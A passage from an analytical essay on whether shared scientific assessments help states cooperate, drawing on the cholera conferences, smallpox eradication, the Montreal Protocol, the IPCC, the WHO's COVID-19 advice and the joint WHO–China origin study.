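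The agreement also burdened some states more than others. The European powers wanted to stop cholera in the Ottoman Empire before it reached them. According to Huber, their plans gave foreigners most of the seats on the Ottoman health council, while the Ottoman Empire and Egypt were to pay most of the cost of the barrier. Delegates from these countries and Persia had little influence. In the terms Cash and colleagues later used, the science became more credible between 1851 and 1892, but the people who had to live with the quarantine stations still saw the process as illegitimate.

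### Smallpox

Doctors had no comparable dispute about smallpox. They had known since Edward Jenner's experiments of 1796 that vaccination protected people, and by the 1950s most rich countries had eliminated the disease. But experts disagreed about whether it could be eradicated worldwide.

In 1958 the Soviet Union, which had only recently returned to the WHO after a boycott of several years, proposed eradicating smallpox. Its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, presented the proposal in Minneapolis at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states. He opened with a letter in which Thomas Jefferson had told Jenner that future nations would know smallpox only from history. The assembly endorsed eradication the next year but provided little money. The WHO was putting its resources into a malaria campaign that was running into trouble, and its Director-General,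 Marcelino Candau, doubted that smallpox could be eradicated. The assembly did not approve a proper budget until 1966, when a motion for about $2.4 million for the first year passed by two votes.

An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from Geneva. He later recalled that Candau had wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame when the programme failed. The two superpowers divided the work in a way that required little trust. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, much of it freeze-dried so that it survived in hot countries without refrigeration. The United States paid for and staffed a large campaign in West and Central Africa, and both countries sent epidemiologists to work for the WHO elsewhere. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

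Smallpox cases were unusually easy to count. Nearly everyone who caught the disease developed a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture card, and survivors usually had scars. The virus had no animal host in which it could spread undetected. Health workers in India went from house to house asking about cases and offered rewards for reporting new ones. Because the goal was zero cases, countries did not have to negotiate a target. International commissions checked each country for at least two years after its last known case before certifying it as free of the disease, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's reports of progress.

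Counting cases also improved the method of vaccination. The programme had set out to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in affected countries. In late 1966, a team in eastern Nigeria was short of vaccine, so it traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it instead. Transmission stopped although much of the population remained unvaccinated. Similar results elsewhere persuaded the programme to rely mainly on this method. Experts therefore agreed that smallpox could be eradicated, and how to do it, only after states had begun to cooperate.

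During the COVID-19 pandemic, the columnist and historian Stephen Mihm cited the eradication of smallpox as evidence that geopolitical rivalries need not prevent an effective response to disease. He was right, but eradication required little of the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither could gain an advantage from the survival of smallpox in Bangladesh, and both would save money once they could stop vaccinating their own people. The vaccine was old and cheap, and no company's future depended on it. Most dangers that governments now ask scientists to assess lack several of these features.

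### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. For more than a decade this remained a prediction based on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and the models' estimates of ozone loss rose and fell as chemists revised their measurements.

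The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suggested changes in air circulation or the solar cycle.

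An international assessment by about 150 scientists, published in 1986, gave negotiators a common account of ozone chemistry, but the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still unsettled. The negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions and relied on the longer-term forecasts. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft flying from southern Chile were then still measuring the chemistry inside the hole.

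The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA and other agencies, reported in March 1988. It found that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had declined by roughly 2 to 3 per cent since 1969, and that the evidence strongly indicated man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. The scientific agreement that Cooper's argument seems to require came six months after the treaty. Cooper could fairly answer that the negotiators of 1987, unlike those of 1851, already agreed on the basic mechanism. But the argument then becomes the weaker claim that states need to agree on enough of the science, and it is hard to say beforehand how much is enough.

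The panel's report had a rapid effect on DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in production. Later that month, after the panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Little else could have changed its view in under three weeks. But DuPont had been developing substitutes, and the treaty had already created a market for them, so giving up CFCs cost the company less than it would have in 1980.

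National interests also help explain why governments signed before the doubts were settled. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would benefit the United States more than a hundred times as much as it cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and that the benefits of acting alone would also have been many times the cost. By that estimate, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Other governments were less enthusiastic, particularly those of Britain and France, whose chemical companies exported CFCs. The protocol restricted trade with non-members, which gave reluctant countries a reason to join. In 1990 richer parties agreed to a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes.

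The drafters also allowed for the remaining uncertainty by requiring the parties to review the controls at least every four years in the light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. When the evidence pointed to worse damage, the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Much of the scientific assessment that made the protocol effective therefore came after governments had signed it and promised to act on what they learned. In his study of the case, Haas credited a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with much of the success, which is plausible, though unusually favourable economics also helped.

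### Climate

Governments created the IPCC in 1988, partly in the hope of repeating this success. By then an informal group of scientists was already advising on greenhouse gases. Some governments, above all the United States, preferred a body whose work they could oversee, and the result is a hybrid in which scientists write the reports and governments commission and approve them. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, which proposes that a large AI conference borrow from the process, describes much of how it works. The main steps in producing a report are these:

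1. Experts draft an outline, and government delegates agree on it.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.
3. The authors assess published research in one of three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They look for agreement through discussion and do not vote.
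4. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to each comment.
5. The authors write a Summary for Policymakers of a few dozen pages, on which governments comment in writing.
6. Delegates and authors meet for a week or more and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects to the wording.
7. The governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

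If the authors cannot settle a question, they say how sure they are in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. They can also describe competing interpretations. The 234 authors who worked on the 2021 report on the physical science dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

In the approval session, a chair puts each sentence on a screen and delegates propose changes. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that the underlying chapters do not support. If delegates cannot agree, a smaller group meets separately to work out the wording. At the 1995 session in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that humans were changing the climate. Delegates argued at length over the draft's description of human influence as "appreciable" and settled on "discernible".

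Governments find the summary harder to disown because they approved each sentence, and their negotiators can use it as a common starting point without arguing about the science again. But approval does not guarantee later support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which they had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had all taken part in the approval process, refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

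Critics argue that a text is bound to be cautious if any government can block it. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the 2014 report on limiting climate change, complained publicly that delegates had cut about three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, because any sentence that made a single government uncomfortable had to be removed. Delegates also removed figures that showed emissions by countries' income group, which might have influenced later negotiations over who would have to pay. Because the authors have a veto, governments cannot easily insert false statements, but they can still delete or blur true ones.

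Scientists can also be overcautious without government influence, however. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because their profession rewards restraint and punishes false alarms more than missed ones. Their examples include the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, whose upper figure of 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster in future. The IPCC explained in the text that it knew too little to quantify this effect, but many readers remembered only the 59 centimetres.

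The best-known error in an IPCC report overstated the danger. A chapter of the 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a date taken from a campaign group's publication and wrong by a wide margin. Governments had accepted the chapter as a whole. The error did not appear in the summary, which they had approved line by line. This and other complaints led to an independent review of the IPCC's procedures in 2010. Line-by-line approval of the summary is therefore probably worthwhile despite its drawbacks, so long as the full chapters remain available to readers who want blunter wording. The drawbacks are greater when a danger is moving fast, because the whole process takes years.

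The IPCC's conclusions have become firmer. In 2001 it judged it likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, in 2007 very likely and in 2013 extremely likely, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Over roughly the same period, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose to about 60 per cent above their 1990 level. Bommasani credits the IPCC with materially improving climate outcomes and notes that its reports have been closely tied to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. But the timing shows only that governments had the reports when they negotiated. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. That is lower than its estimates at the time of the Paris Agreement, though the falling price of solar power and batteries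 may have done more to lower the estimate than any assessment.

Cutting carbon dioxide means replacing most of the world's energy supply, whereas a small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs. Climate scientists also know only roughly where dangerous thresholds lie, and cooperation collapsed under this kind of uncertainty in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Greater certainty that humans are causing the warming does not locate the thresholds more precisely or settle who should pay.

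### What four cases can and cannot prove

A single case can disprove a claim that something always happens. Climate change shows that scientific agreement does not guarantee strong cooperation. Ozone shows that states can sign a costly treaty while important scientific questions remain open, and smallpox eradication shows that they can start a campaign before most experts believe it will succeed.

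Four cases cannot show how often assessments help, or by how much. Historians and political scientists remember these four because states eventually met and signed something, or failed in public. Nobody has listed the dangers on which scientists agreed but governments never held a conference. The cases are also not independent, since the founders of the IPCC had watched the ozone negotiations, and the WHO, which ran the smallpox programme, grew out of the bodies that followed the cholera conferences.

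Cost and scientific knowledge also overlap as explanations for cooperation. For smallpox and ozone, the science was good and action was cheap for the countries that led it. For climate change, the science is good but action has been expensive. These three cases are consistent with cost alone deciding whether states act. The cholera case suggests that science also matters, since knowledge of the bacterium itself lowered the cost of an agreement. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which states together prevented a well-understood danger at very high cost, and none of the four is such a case.

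Changes within a single case are better evidence, because more of the background stays the same. DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is the clearest sign in these histories that an assessment changed what a powerful actor did, but DuPont was a company and already had a treaty to comply with. The evidence that assessments change what governments do is weaker, and more recent experience is discouraging. Welsh argues in *Addressing Collective Action Problems* that the main difficulty during COVID-19 was a lack of political cooperation among governments, rather than a lack of coordination among scientists.

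## The WHO's scientific advice during COVID-19 and whether governments followed it

Laboratories around the world coordinated well on the virus itself, agreeing within weeks of the first reports on what was causing the disease and how to test for it. Scientists took far longer to agree on how it spread and what would prevent infection. The WHO had to advise governments on those questions before there was enough evidence to settle them, and each government decided how much of the advice to follow.

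### What laboratories could settle

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the WHO's member states, gives the fullest timeline. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced nearly all of the virus's genome by 2 January 2020. On 5 January a Shanghai laboratory submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open database. Chinese scientists had isolated the virus by 7 January and had a chemical test for it by 10 January. The Shanghai laboratory's sequence became public on 11 January.

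Any laboratory with a patient sample and a sequencing machine can easily check the virus's genome, a string of about 30,000 chemical letters, by sequencing it again and comparing the results. An invented or careless sequence would soon have been discovered, because Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January and Japan reported one on 16 January, and both countries could check China's sequence against samples from their own patients.

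The standard test, PCR, is designed from the virus's genome. A laboratory adds short pieces of DNA that attach only to a matching stretch of the virus's genetic material. Each round of heating and cooling roughly doubles the copies of that stretch, so 30 rounds turn one copy into about a billion, which a machine can detect. A team in Berlin designed such a test in January without a sample of the virus, and the WHO put the instructions online. A sample without the virus should contain nothing to copy, so laboratories can check any PCR test by running it on samples they know are virus-free. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out faulty test kits in early February, state laboratories ran this check and reported the fault within days.

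Vaccines took longer, but the method for judging them was just as widely accepted. Pfizer and BioNTech randomly gave about 43,000 people either their vaccine or salt water, without telling them or their doctors which. Of the 170 people who fell ill with COVID-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received salt water and 8 the vaccine. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162). Trials also settled arguments about treatment. By June 2020, according to the Independent Panel, a large British trial had shown that the steroid dexamethasone worked and that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the American and Brazilian presidents had promoted, did not.

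Virologists and trial statisticians therefore had what Haas called shared tests of validity, and a government that disliked a result could have its own scientists repeat the work. The disputes described next were about how people infect one another in homes, hospitals and buses, which scientists could not determine from a single sample or with a single machine.

### Human-to-human transmission and the January alarm

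The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 in three ways. Its office in China saw a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission, an internet monitoring system picked up a news report, and health officials in Taiwan wrote to ask for more information. The WHO asked China to verify the reports and alerted all governments on 5 January.

There were already signs that the disease could pass between people. The Independent Panel describes a family in which a woman fell ill after visiting the Wuhan seafood market, and her husband and son fell ill without having been there. But according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, the Wuhan health commission reported no evidence of person-to-person spread, and Wang Guangfa, an expert sent from Beijing, declared the virus under control on 11 January, ten days before announcing that he had caught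 it.

On 14 January the WHO wrote on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. The same day Maria Van Kerkhove, one of its epidemiologists, told reporters that limited transmission was possible, mainly within families, and the organisation had already advised hospitals to protect their staff. The tweet accurately summarised what China had reported, but a health minister could easily have read it to mean that the virus probably did not spread between people. Taiwanese officials later said they had hinted at contagion in their message of 31 December by mentioning that patients were in isolation. The WHO replied that the message did not mention transmission between people.

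On 20 January, Chinese experts ended the uncertainty by confirming on national television that the disease was spreading from person to person and that health workers had caught it.

The remaining argument is about the standard of proof. The WHO followed its usual practice of reporting the balance of the existing evidence. The Independent Panel thinks the WHO could also have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission until the evidence showed otherwise, as a precaution suited to any new respiratory virus. This seems right, because wrongly assuming transmission would have inconvenienced hospitals and used up some of their equipment, whereas failing to assume it let the virus spread unnoticed. The panel admits it had the benefit of hindsight.

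A similar question divided the Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise the Director-General on whether to declare an international emergency. They met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. Those against a declaration pointed to the small number of cases abroad, and some disliked having only two options, to declare an emergency or not. The committee met again after the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had visited China, and recommended a declaration. Tedros made it on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting, so the disagreement delayed the declaration by about a week.

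### Masks

In late January the WHO advised that people without symptoms did not need masks in public, because it had no evidence that masks protected them. It repeated this advice on 6 April. By then several governments were recommending or requiring masks. The Czech Republic had made face coverings compulsory in March, and the CDC had begun recommending cloth masks to Americans on 3 April. George Gao, head of China's disease control agency, had said that people in Europe and the United States were making a big mistake by not wearing masks. In the *British Medical Journal*, Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues argued that governments should not wait for trials, because masks were cheap and the possible benefit was large.

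New evidence about when infected people spread the virus had weakened the WHO's position. A study published in April estimated that 44 per cent of infections came from people who had not yet developed symptoms. Advising only people with symptoms to wear masks or stay at home would not prevent those infections, because the people spreading the virus would not know the advice applied to them. On 5 June the WHO changed its advice and told governments to encourage people to wear fabric masks where the virus was circulating and they could not keep their distance.

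Scarcity had also influenced the earlier advice. The Independent Panel reports that Tedros warned in early February of four-to-six-month delays in the supply of masks and protective suits, and that by March manufacturers could not meet about 40 per cent of the need. The WHO's April guidance sensibly asked the public to leave medical masks for health workers, but it also said there was no evidence that masks worked for healthy people. Readers could reasonably wonder whether the shortage had affected the WHO's assessment of the evidence. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the WHO made its advice more relevant to governments short of masks but lost some credibility by doing so.

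Later trials of masks gave less clear results than the vaccine trials had. A Danish trial with about 6,000 people found infection in 1.8 per cent of those told to wear surgical masks and in 2.1 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. It measured only whether masks protected the wearer. In a larger trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, which ran from late 2020 into 2021, researchers promoted masks in half the villages. The share of people wearing them rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. This trial measured the effect of raising mask use by 29 percentage points, not the effect of wearing a mask properly all day, and scientists still disagree about how far such results apply elsewhere. Most governments had already decided on their mask policies when the results appeared.

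### Airborne spread

Infection-control specialists had long divided exhaled particles into two classes. Those larger than five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) were droplets, which supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two. Smaller ones were aerosols, which could float across a room. On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, and labelled the claim a fact. It said that the virus spread mainly through droplets too heavy to hang in the air.

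Physicists who study aerosols thought the dividing line between droplets and aerosols was too low. In still air, a particle of 100 micrometres falls from mouth height to the floor in about five seconds, but one of five micrometres takes about half an hour. Many particles classed as droplets therefore stay in the air long enough for someone else to inhale them. Outbreaks also supported this view. On 10 March, 61 people, one of them already ill, attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, and 53 of them had or developed the disease, though few could have been within coughing range of the ill singer.

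Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, and 35 colleagues put this case to the WHO in early April but did not persuade its advisers. In July Morawska and the American researcher Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, to recognise airborne spread. They called for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding indoors. Their opponents, many of them hospital infection-control specialists, replied that an airborne virus should behave like measles. One measles patient infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, whereas early estimates for the new virus were two or three. They also saw little sign that staff wearing ordinary surgical masks caught the virus more often than staff wearing tight-fitting respirators. The comparison with measles was weak, because the number of people a patient infects measures how contagious a disease is and is little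 guide to how it spreads.

The WHO changed its position in stages. Three days after the appeal appeared, it acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021 it stated that aerosols could carry the virus further than a metre, but it did not use the word "airborne" in its public explanation until December 2021. The CDC was also reluctant to use the word, according to *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

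The WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens*, published in April 2024, concedes that different disciplines had used "airborne" in different ways and that this may have contributed to the confusion. The experts consulted proposed calling everything a sick person breathes out "infectious respiratory particles", regardless of size, and dropping the division between droplets and aerosols. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, had said when she left in 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

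The difficulty arose partly because the two groups of experts trusted different kinds of evidence. Hospital specialists wanted trials and outbreak studies, while the physicists relied on air measurements and mechanics. Practical concerns probably contributed too. Hospitals that classify a disease as "airborne" need respirators and specially ventilated rooms to treat it, and in early 2020 many had neither to spare. People have a reason to set a high standard of proof for using a scientific term when using it commits them to expensive measures.

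### What the WHO could ask of governments

The International Health Regulations let the WHO use news reports and other unofficial sources, but it must then ask the government concerned to verify the information. It also needs a government's consent to visit. China did not agree to a visit to Wuhan until 15 January 2020, and the team arrived on 20 January. While the WHO was praising China in public, its officials complained privately that China was sharing too little data, according to recordings the Associated Press later obtained. The WHO has to be careful about offending governments because it needs their permission to get information. The Independent Panel concluded that the regulations, with their confidentiality rules and step-by-step verification, constrained rapid action more than they helped it.

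The WHO's recommendations are not binding, but a state that goes beyond them takes on certain duties, as Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*. Its measures must rest on science and must not restrict travel more than the reasonable alternatives would. If they significantly interfere with traffic, for instance by refusing people entry, the state must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. It must also review the measures within three months. Nobody can punish a state that ignores these duties. By early February 2020, at least two thirds of the countries with such restrictions had not reported them to the WHO.

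These rules exist because a country that reports an outbreak honestly may lose trade and tourists, which could discourage other countries from reporting theirs. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa.

### Travel restrictions against WHO advice

When Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, the WHO recommended against travel and trade restrictions. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes what happened to this advice in Oman. Seif Al-Abri, the official in charge of disease surveillance, passed it to a government committee on 3 February. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

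Compliance during the earlier Ebola outbreak provides a baseline. For *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched government websites and asked embassies about the rules each country had applied to travellers from the affected parts of West Africa. Of the 187 states with usable information, 23 per cent had barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 8 per cent had imposed other substantial restrictions. The rest, more than two thirds, had broadly complied with the WHO's recommendations.

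Worsnop and colleagues recorded when each state first imposed a travel restriction during COVID-19, such as quarantine, an entry ban or a flight suspension. By the end of March 2020, every party to the International Health Regulations had done so. First restrictions were most numerous in the days after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January and after it began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for the spread of the disease, media coverage and other events. Several governments, including those of Japan, Argentina and the United States, cited one of the two announcements as a reason for their restrictions.

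Governments seem to have believed the WHO about the danger but rejected its advice on how to respond. Worsnop and colleagues explain this with the distinction between a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma. The regulations treat the problem as a coordination game, in which governments only need to know which measures are sensible and will then all adopt them. But many governments are in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because they are under political pressure to close the border whatever others do and face no penalty for it. A stronger WHO warning increases that pressure. The evidence for a causal effect is good but not conclusive, since the WHO issues warnings when an outbreak is getting worse, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of a warning from that of the news that prompted it.

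For *The adoption of international travel measures*, Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024) checked and expanded a WHO database, recording 11,431 measures in 2020. More than 60 per cent of WHO member states had adopted some travel measure before 30 January. But Grépin and colleagues include travel warnings and health screening at airports, which are compatible with the WHO's advice, while Worsnop and colleagues count only restrictions. Together, the studies suggest that most governments began with mild measures and went beyond the advice after that date. The studies share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

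Low compliance with the WHO's advice reflects its limited influence, but it is a poor measure of how scientific governments were, because ignoring the advice was not necessarily a mistake. Grépin and colleagues write that the evidence has shifted since early 2020 and now supports the view that some measures can be worthwhile, especially quarantine combined with testing, if countries adopt them early and widely enough. They doubt that most countries did so. About half of member states closed their borders completely at some point in the year, many of them when the virus was already circulating at home. New Zealand is the usual example of a country where a restriction worked. It closed its border to foreigners in March 2020 and kept out most infections for well over a year.

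### The advice to act early

On 30 January 2020, the Emergency Committee also advised countries that they could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. The Independent Panel found that only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response then, and called February "a lost month". Many governments took concerted action only in March, when their hospitals were beginning to fill.

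In those weeks, many governments banned flights, which the WHO had advised against, and neglected the contact tracing and distancing it had recommended. Flight bans are quick to announce and affect mainly foreigners, whereas contact tracing needs trained staff and distancing inconveniences voters. The panel's two explanations are that governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the virus's consequences were uncertain. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments behaved similarly when they did not know where the threshold was.

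The panel also reviewed the policies of 28 countries, chosen to include the lowest, middling and highest death rates. Countries that acted early and comprehensively, including South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, did much better. Several Asian governments had created new agencies after the SARS epidemic of 2003. All countries received the same WHO statement on the same day, so the statement cannot explain the differences between them.

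### Copying the neighbours

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 OECD members between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Almost 80 per cent of them adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although they differed greatly in their hospitals, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread.

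The study estimated how quickly countries adopted national measures, such as closing schools or workplaces, after their first confirmed case. Each time another country in the same region adopted a measure, the rate at which the remaining countries adopted it rose by about 32 per cent, with a margin of error from 13 to 54 per cent. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of how soon it acted. Countries with more hospital beds waited longer, which suggests some attention to local needs. More democratic countries were slower to act but more sensitive to what their neighbours did. Allowing for the WHO's announcement of 11 March did not change the main results.

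The epidemic itself could explain some of this. Neighbouring countries faced it at about the same time, and a government that saw Italian hospitals overflow in early March had good reason to act before its own deaths rose. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) helps test this explanation because it follows OECD countries through several waves, until March 2022. Governments tended to tighten their rules in the days after their neighbours did, but showed no similar tendency to relax them after their neighbours did. If governments had only been responding to a shared epidemic, relaxation should have spread as well.

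One of the three researchers summarised the work in *Policy emulation and government intervention*, published by the free-market think tank IREF. A typical rise in neighbouring countries' strictness affected a government's own strictness roughly twice as much as a typical rise in deaths at home, and policies spread from the nearest countries whether or not those countries had controlled the virus well. The summary concludes that governments were probably too strict for too long, but the statistics alone cannot establish this because they measure how rules spread, not how many lives the rules saved.

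Copying is attractive because a minister who does the same as a neighbouring country is hard to accuse of negligence, even if both turn out to be wrong. The WHO's advice on borders offered less of this protection, since hardly any government was following it by mid-March.

### Trust and political settlements

*Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues, 2021) offers another reason why the same expertise had such different effects. More than 60 researchers used case studies to describe how 16 countries, with Indonesia and Peru as affiliates, dealt with the first year of the pandemic. They sorted the countries into three groups by how they fared in health, the economy and politics. "Control" countries such as Taiwan managed all or most of these well. "Consensus" countries such as Germany agreed on a policy but had heavy economic losses, and "chaos" countries such as the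 United States fought over both aims and measures.

Differences in resources did not explain the grouping. Harvard Kennedy School, where Sheila Jasanoff teaches, noted in its summary that the United States ranked first in preparedness and expertise but had almost 2,000 times as many cases per million people as Taiwan. The Independent Panel likewise found that the standard preparedness scores did not predict how countries performed. The United States had scored zero for public confidence in government in the index that ranked it first overall.

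In Verfassungsblog's *A Stress Test for Politics* (2021), Jasanoff and Hilgartner argue that every modern state has a largely unwritten settlement about how much authority citizens delegate to experts and how experts must justify themselves. Swedish health law demands that restrictions be proportionate, and the Dutch prime minister spoke of an "intelligent lockdown" that relied on citizens to understand the reasons for it. Singapore has a tradition of paternalistic government. In their account, people trusted health experts where such a settlement held, but better science could not repair it where politics had already broken it. In March 2021, 82 per cent of American Democrats but only 41 per cent of Republicans considered the outbreak a major threat to the nation's health, while about 82 per cent of each party saw a major threat to the economy. Everyone could see closed shops and lost jobs,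 but many people knew of the danger to health mainly through experts.

This account does not explain how governments treated the WHO's travel advice. Control, consensus and chaos countries all restricted their borders, so the differences between them cannot explain the restrictions. Taiwan, the model of a control country, is not a WHO member, and its measure against travellers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 is the earliest in Grépin and colleagues' data. The account fits domestic measures better. Curini and colleagues found that governments with weaker institutions copied their neighbours more, which suggests that those with stronger institutions trusted their own experts and officials enough to decide for themselves.

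The comparative study is best at explaining whether citizens followed their own governments. Jasanoff and colleagues report better compliance in countries with a tradition of acting together or of deferring to public authorities. One weakness is that they grouped countries partly by political conflict and then found that political conflict distinguished the groups. The groups were also less stable than their labels suggest. By April 2021, for example, Germany was in a third wave and behind the United States in vaccination.

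A statistical study of 177 countries and territories, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, avoids the circularity because it used trust surveys conducted before the pandemic. Countries where people trusted their government and one another more had lower infection rates, while preparedness scores again predicted little. High-trust countries differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that trust prevented infections. It does make it likely that a WHO recommendation had quite different chances of success in high-trust and low-trust countries, even when their governments had accepted it.

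## The inquiry into the virus's origin and the WHO's standing since

Laboratories abroad could check the virus's genome themselves, but evidence about its origin was much harder to share because most of it was in China, in hospital files, market stalls and laboratory records. The search for the origin is a hard test of joint assessment because one state held most of the evidence and other states were ready to blame it for whatever the evidence showed.

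### The terms of the joint study

Governments were trading accusations before any study began. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. In April President Trump suspended payments to the WHO, accusing it of favouring China, and claimed to have seen evidence that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory. When Australia called for an independent inquiry, China's ambassador warned of a consumer boycott, and in May China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said the reason was unfair pricing, but other governments could see that calling for an inquiry might put their trade with China at risk.

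In a compromise resolution that month, the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to identify the virus's "zoonotic source", meaning the animal it came from, and its route into humans. The request did not cover laboratories, and the resolution gave the WHO no new right to enter China or demand records.

The WHO therefore had to negotiate the study with China. The two sides agreed in July 2020 that Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies in Wuhan and that an international team would review the results and help plan longer-term work, according to the joint report that the WHO (2021) published on 30 March 2021. The WHO chose ten outside experts and sent the list to China, which replied two weeks later that it had no objection. With seven people from the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health, the international team had 17 members, the same number as the Chinese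 team. All 34 had an equal say and reached their conclusions jointly, so in practice neither side could publish a finding that the other rejected.

The study in Wuhan lasted 28 days, from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The foreign experts spent the first 14 days in quarantine, working by video. After that they could visit hospitals, markets and laboratories, but only on trips arranged in advance. On 3 February they went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses.

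They mostly reviewed analyses that their Chinese colleagues had already done. For example, 233 health institutions in Wuhan had gone through 76,253 records of patients with respiratory illness in October and November 2019. They picked out 92 possible COVID-19 cases, and after further tests and review concluded that none was COVID-19. But the Chinese reviewers had looked for lung changes typical of severe disease, so they would have missed milder cases. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, later told Reuters that the team had asked for anonymised raw data on the 174 known patients from December 2019 and received only a summary. With the raw data, the team could have checked what investigators had asked each patient and how they had classified the answers.

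### A ranking by consensus

The team rated each route by which the virus might have reached humans on a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". Unlike the IPCC's terms, these ratings had no numerical meaning. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, said the members had debated until they reached a consensus, according to Health Policy Watch.

The team rated a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. It noted in favour of the hypothesis that such accidents happen, that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the closest known relative of the virus, and that another Wuhan laboratory had moved to a site near the Huanan seafood market on 2 December 2019. But it argued that no laboratory was known to have held a close enough relative of the virus, and that the Wuhan laboratories were well run and had found no sign of infection among their staff.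 The team had not inspected the records behind these assurances. It proposed follow-up studies for all the other routes it had considered, but not for a laboratory accident.

Ben Embarek told Danish television in August 2021 that the Chinese members had at first wanted no mention of the laboratory hypothesis, and had then agreed to discuss it only if the report recommended no specific studies. If so, the report left out those studies because of a bargain rather than the team's view of the evidence.

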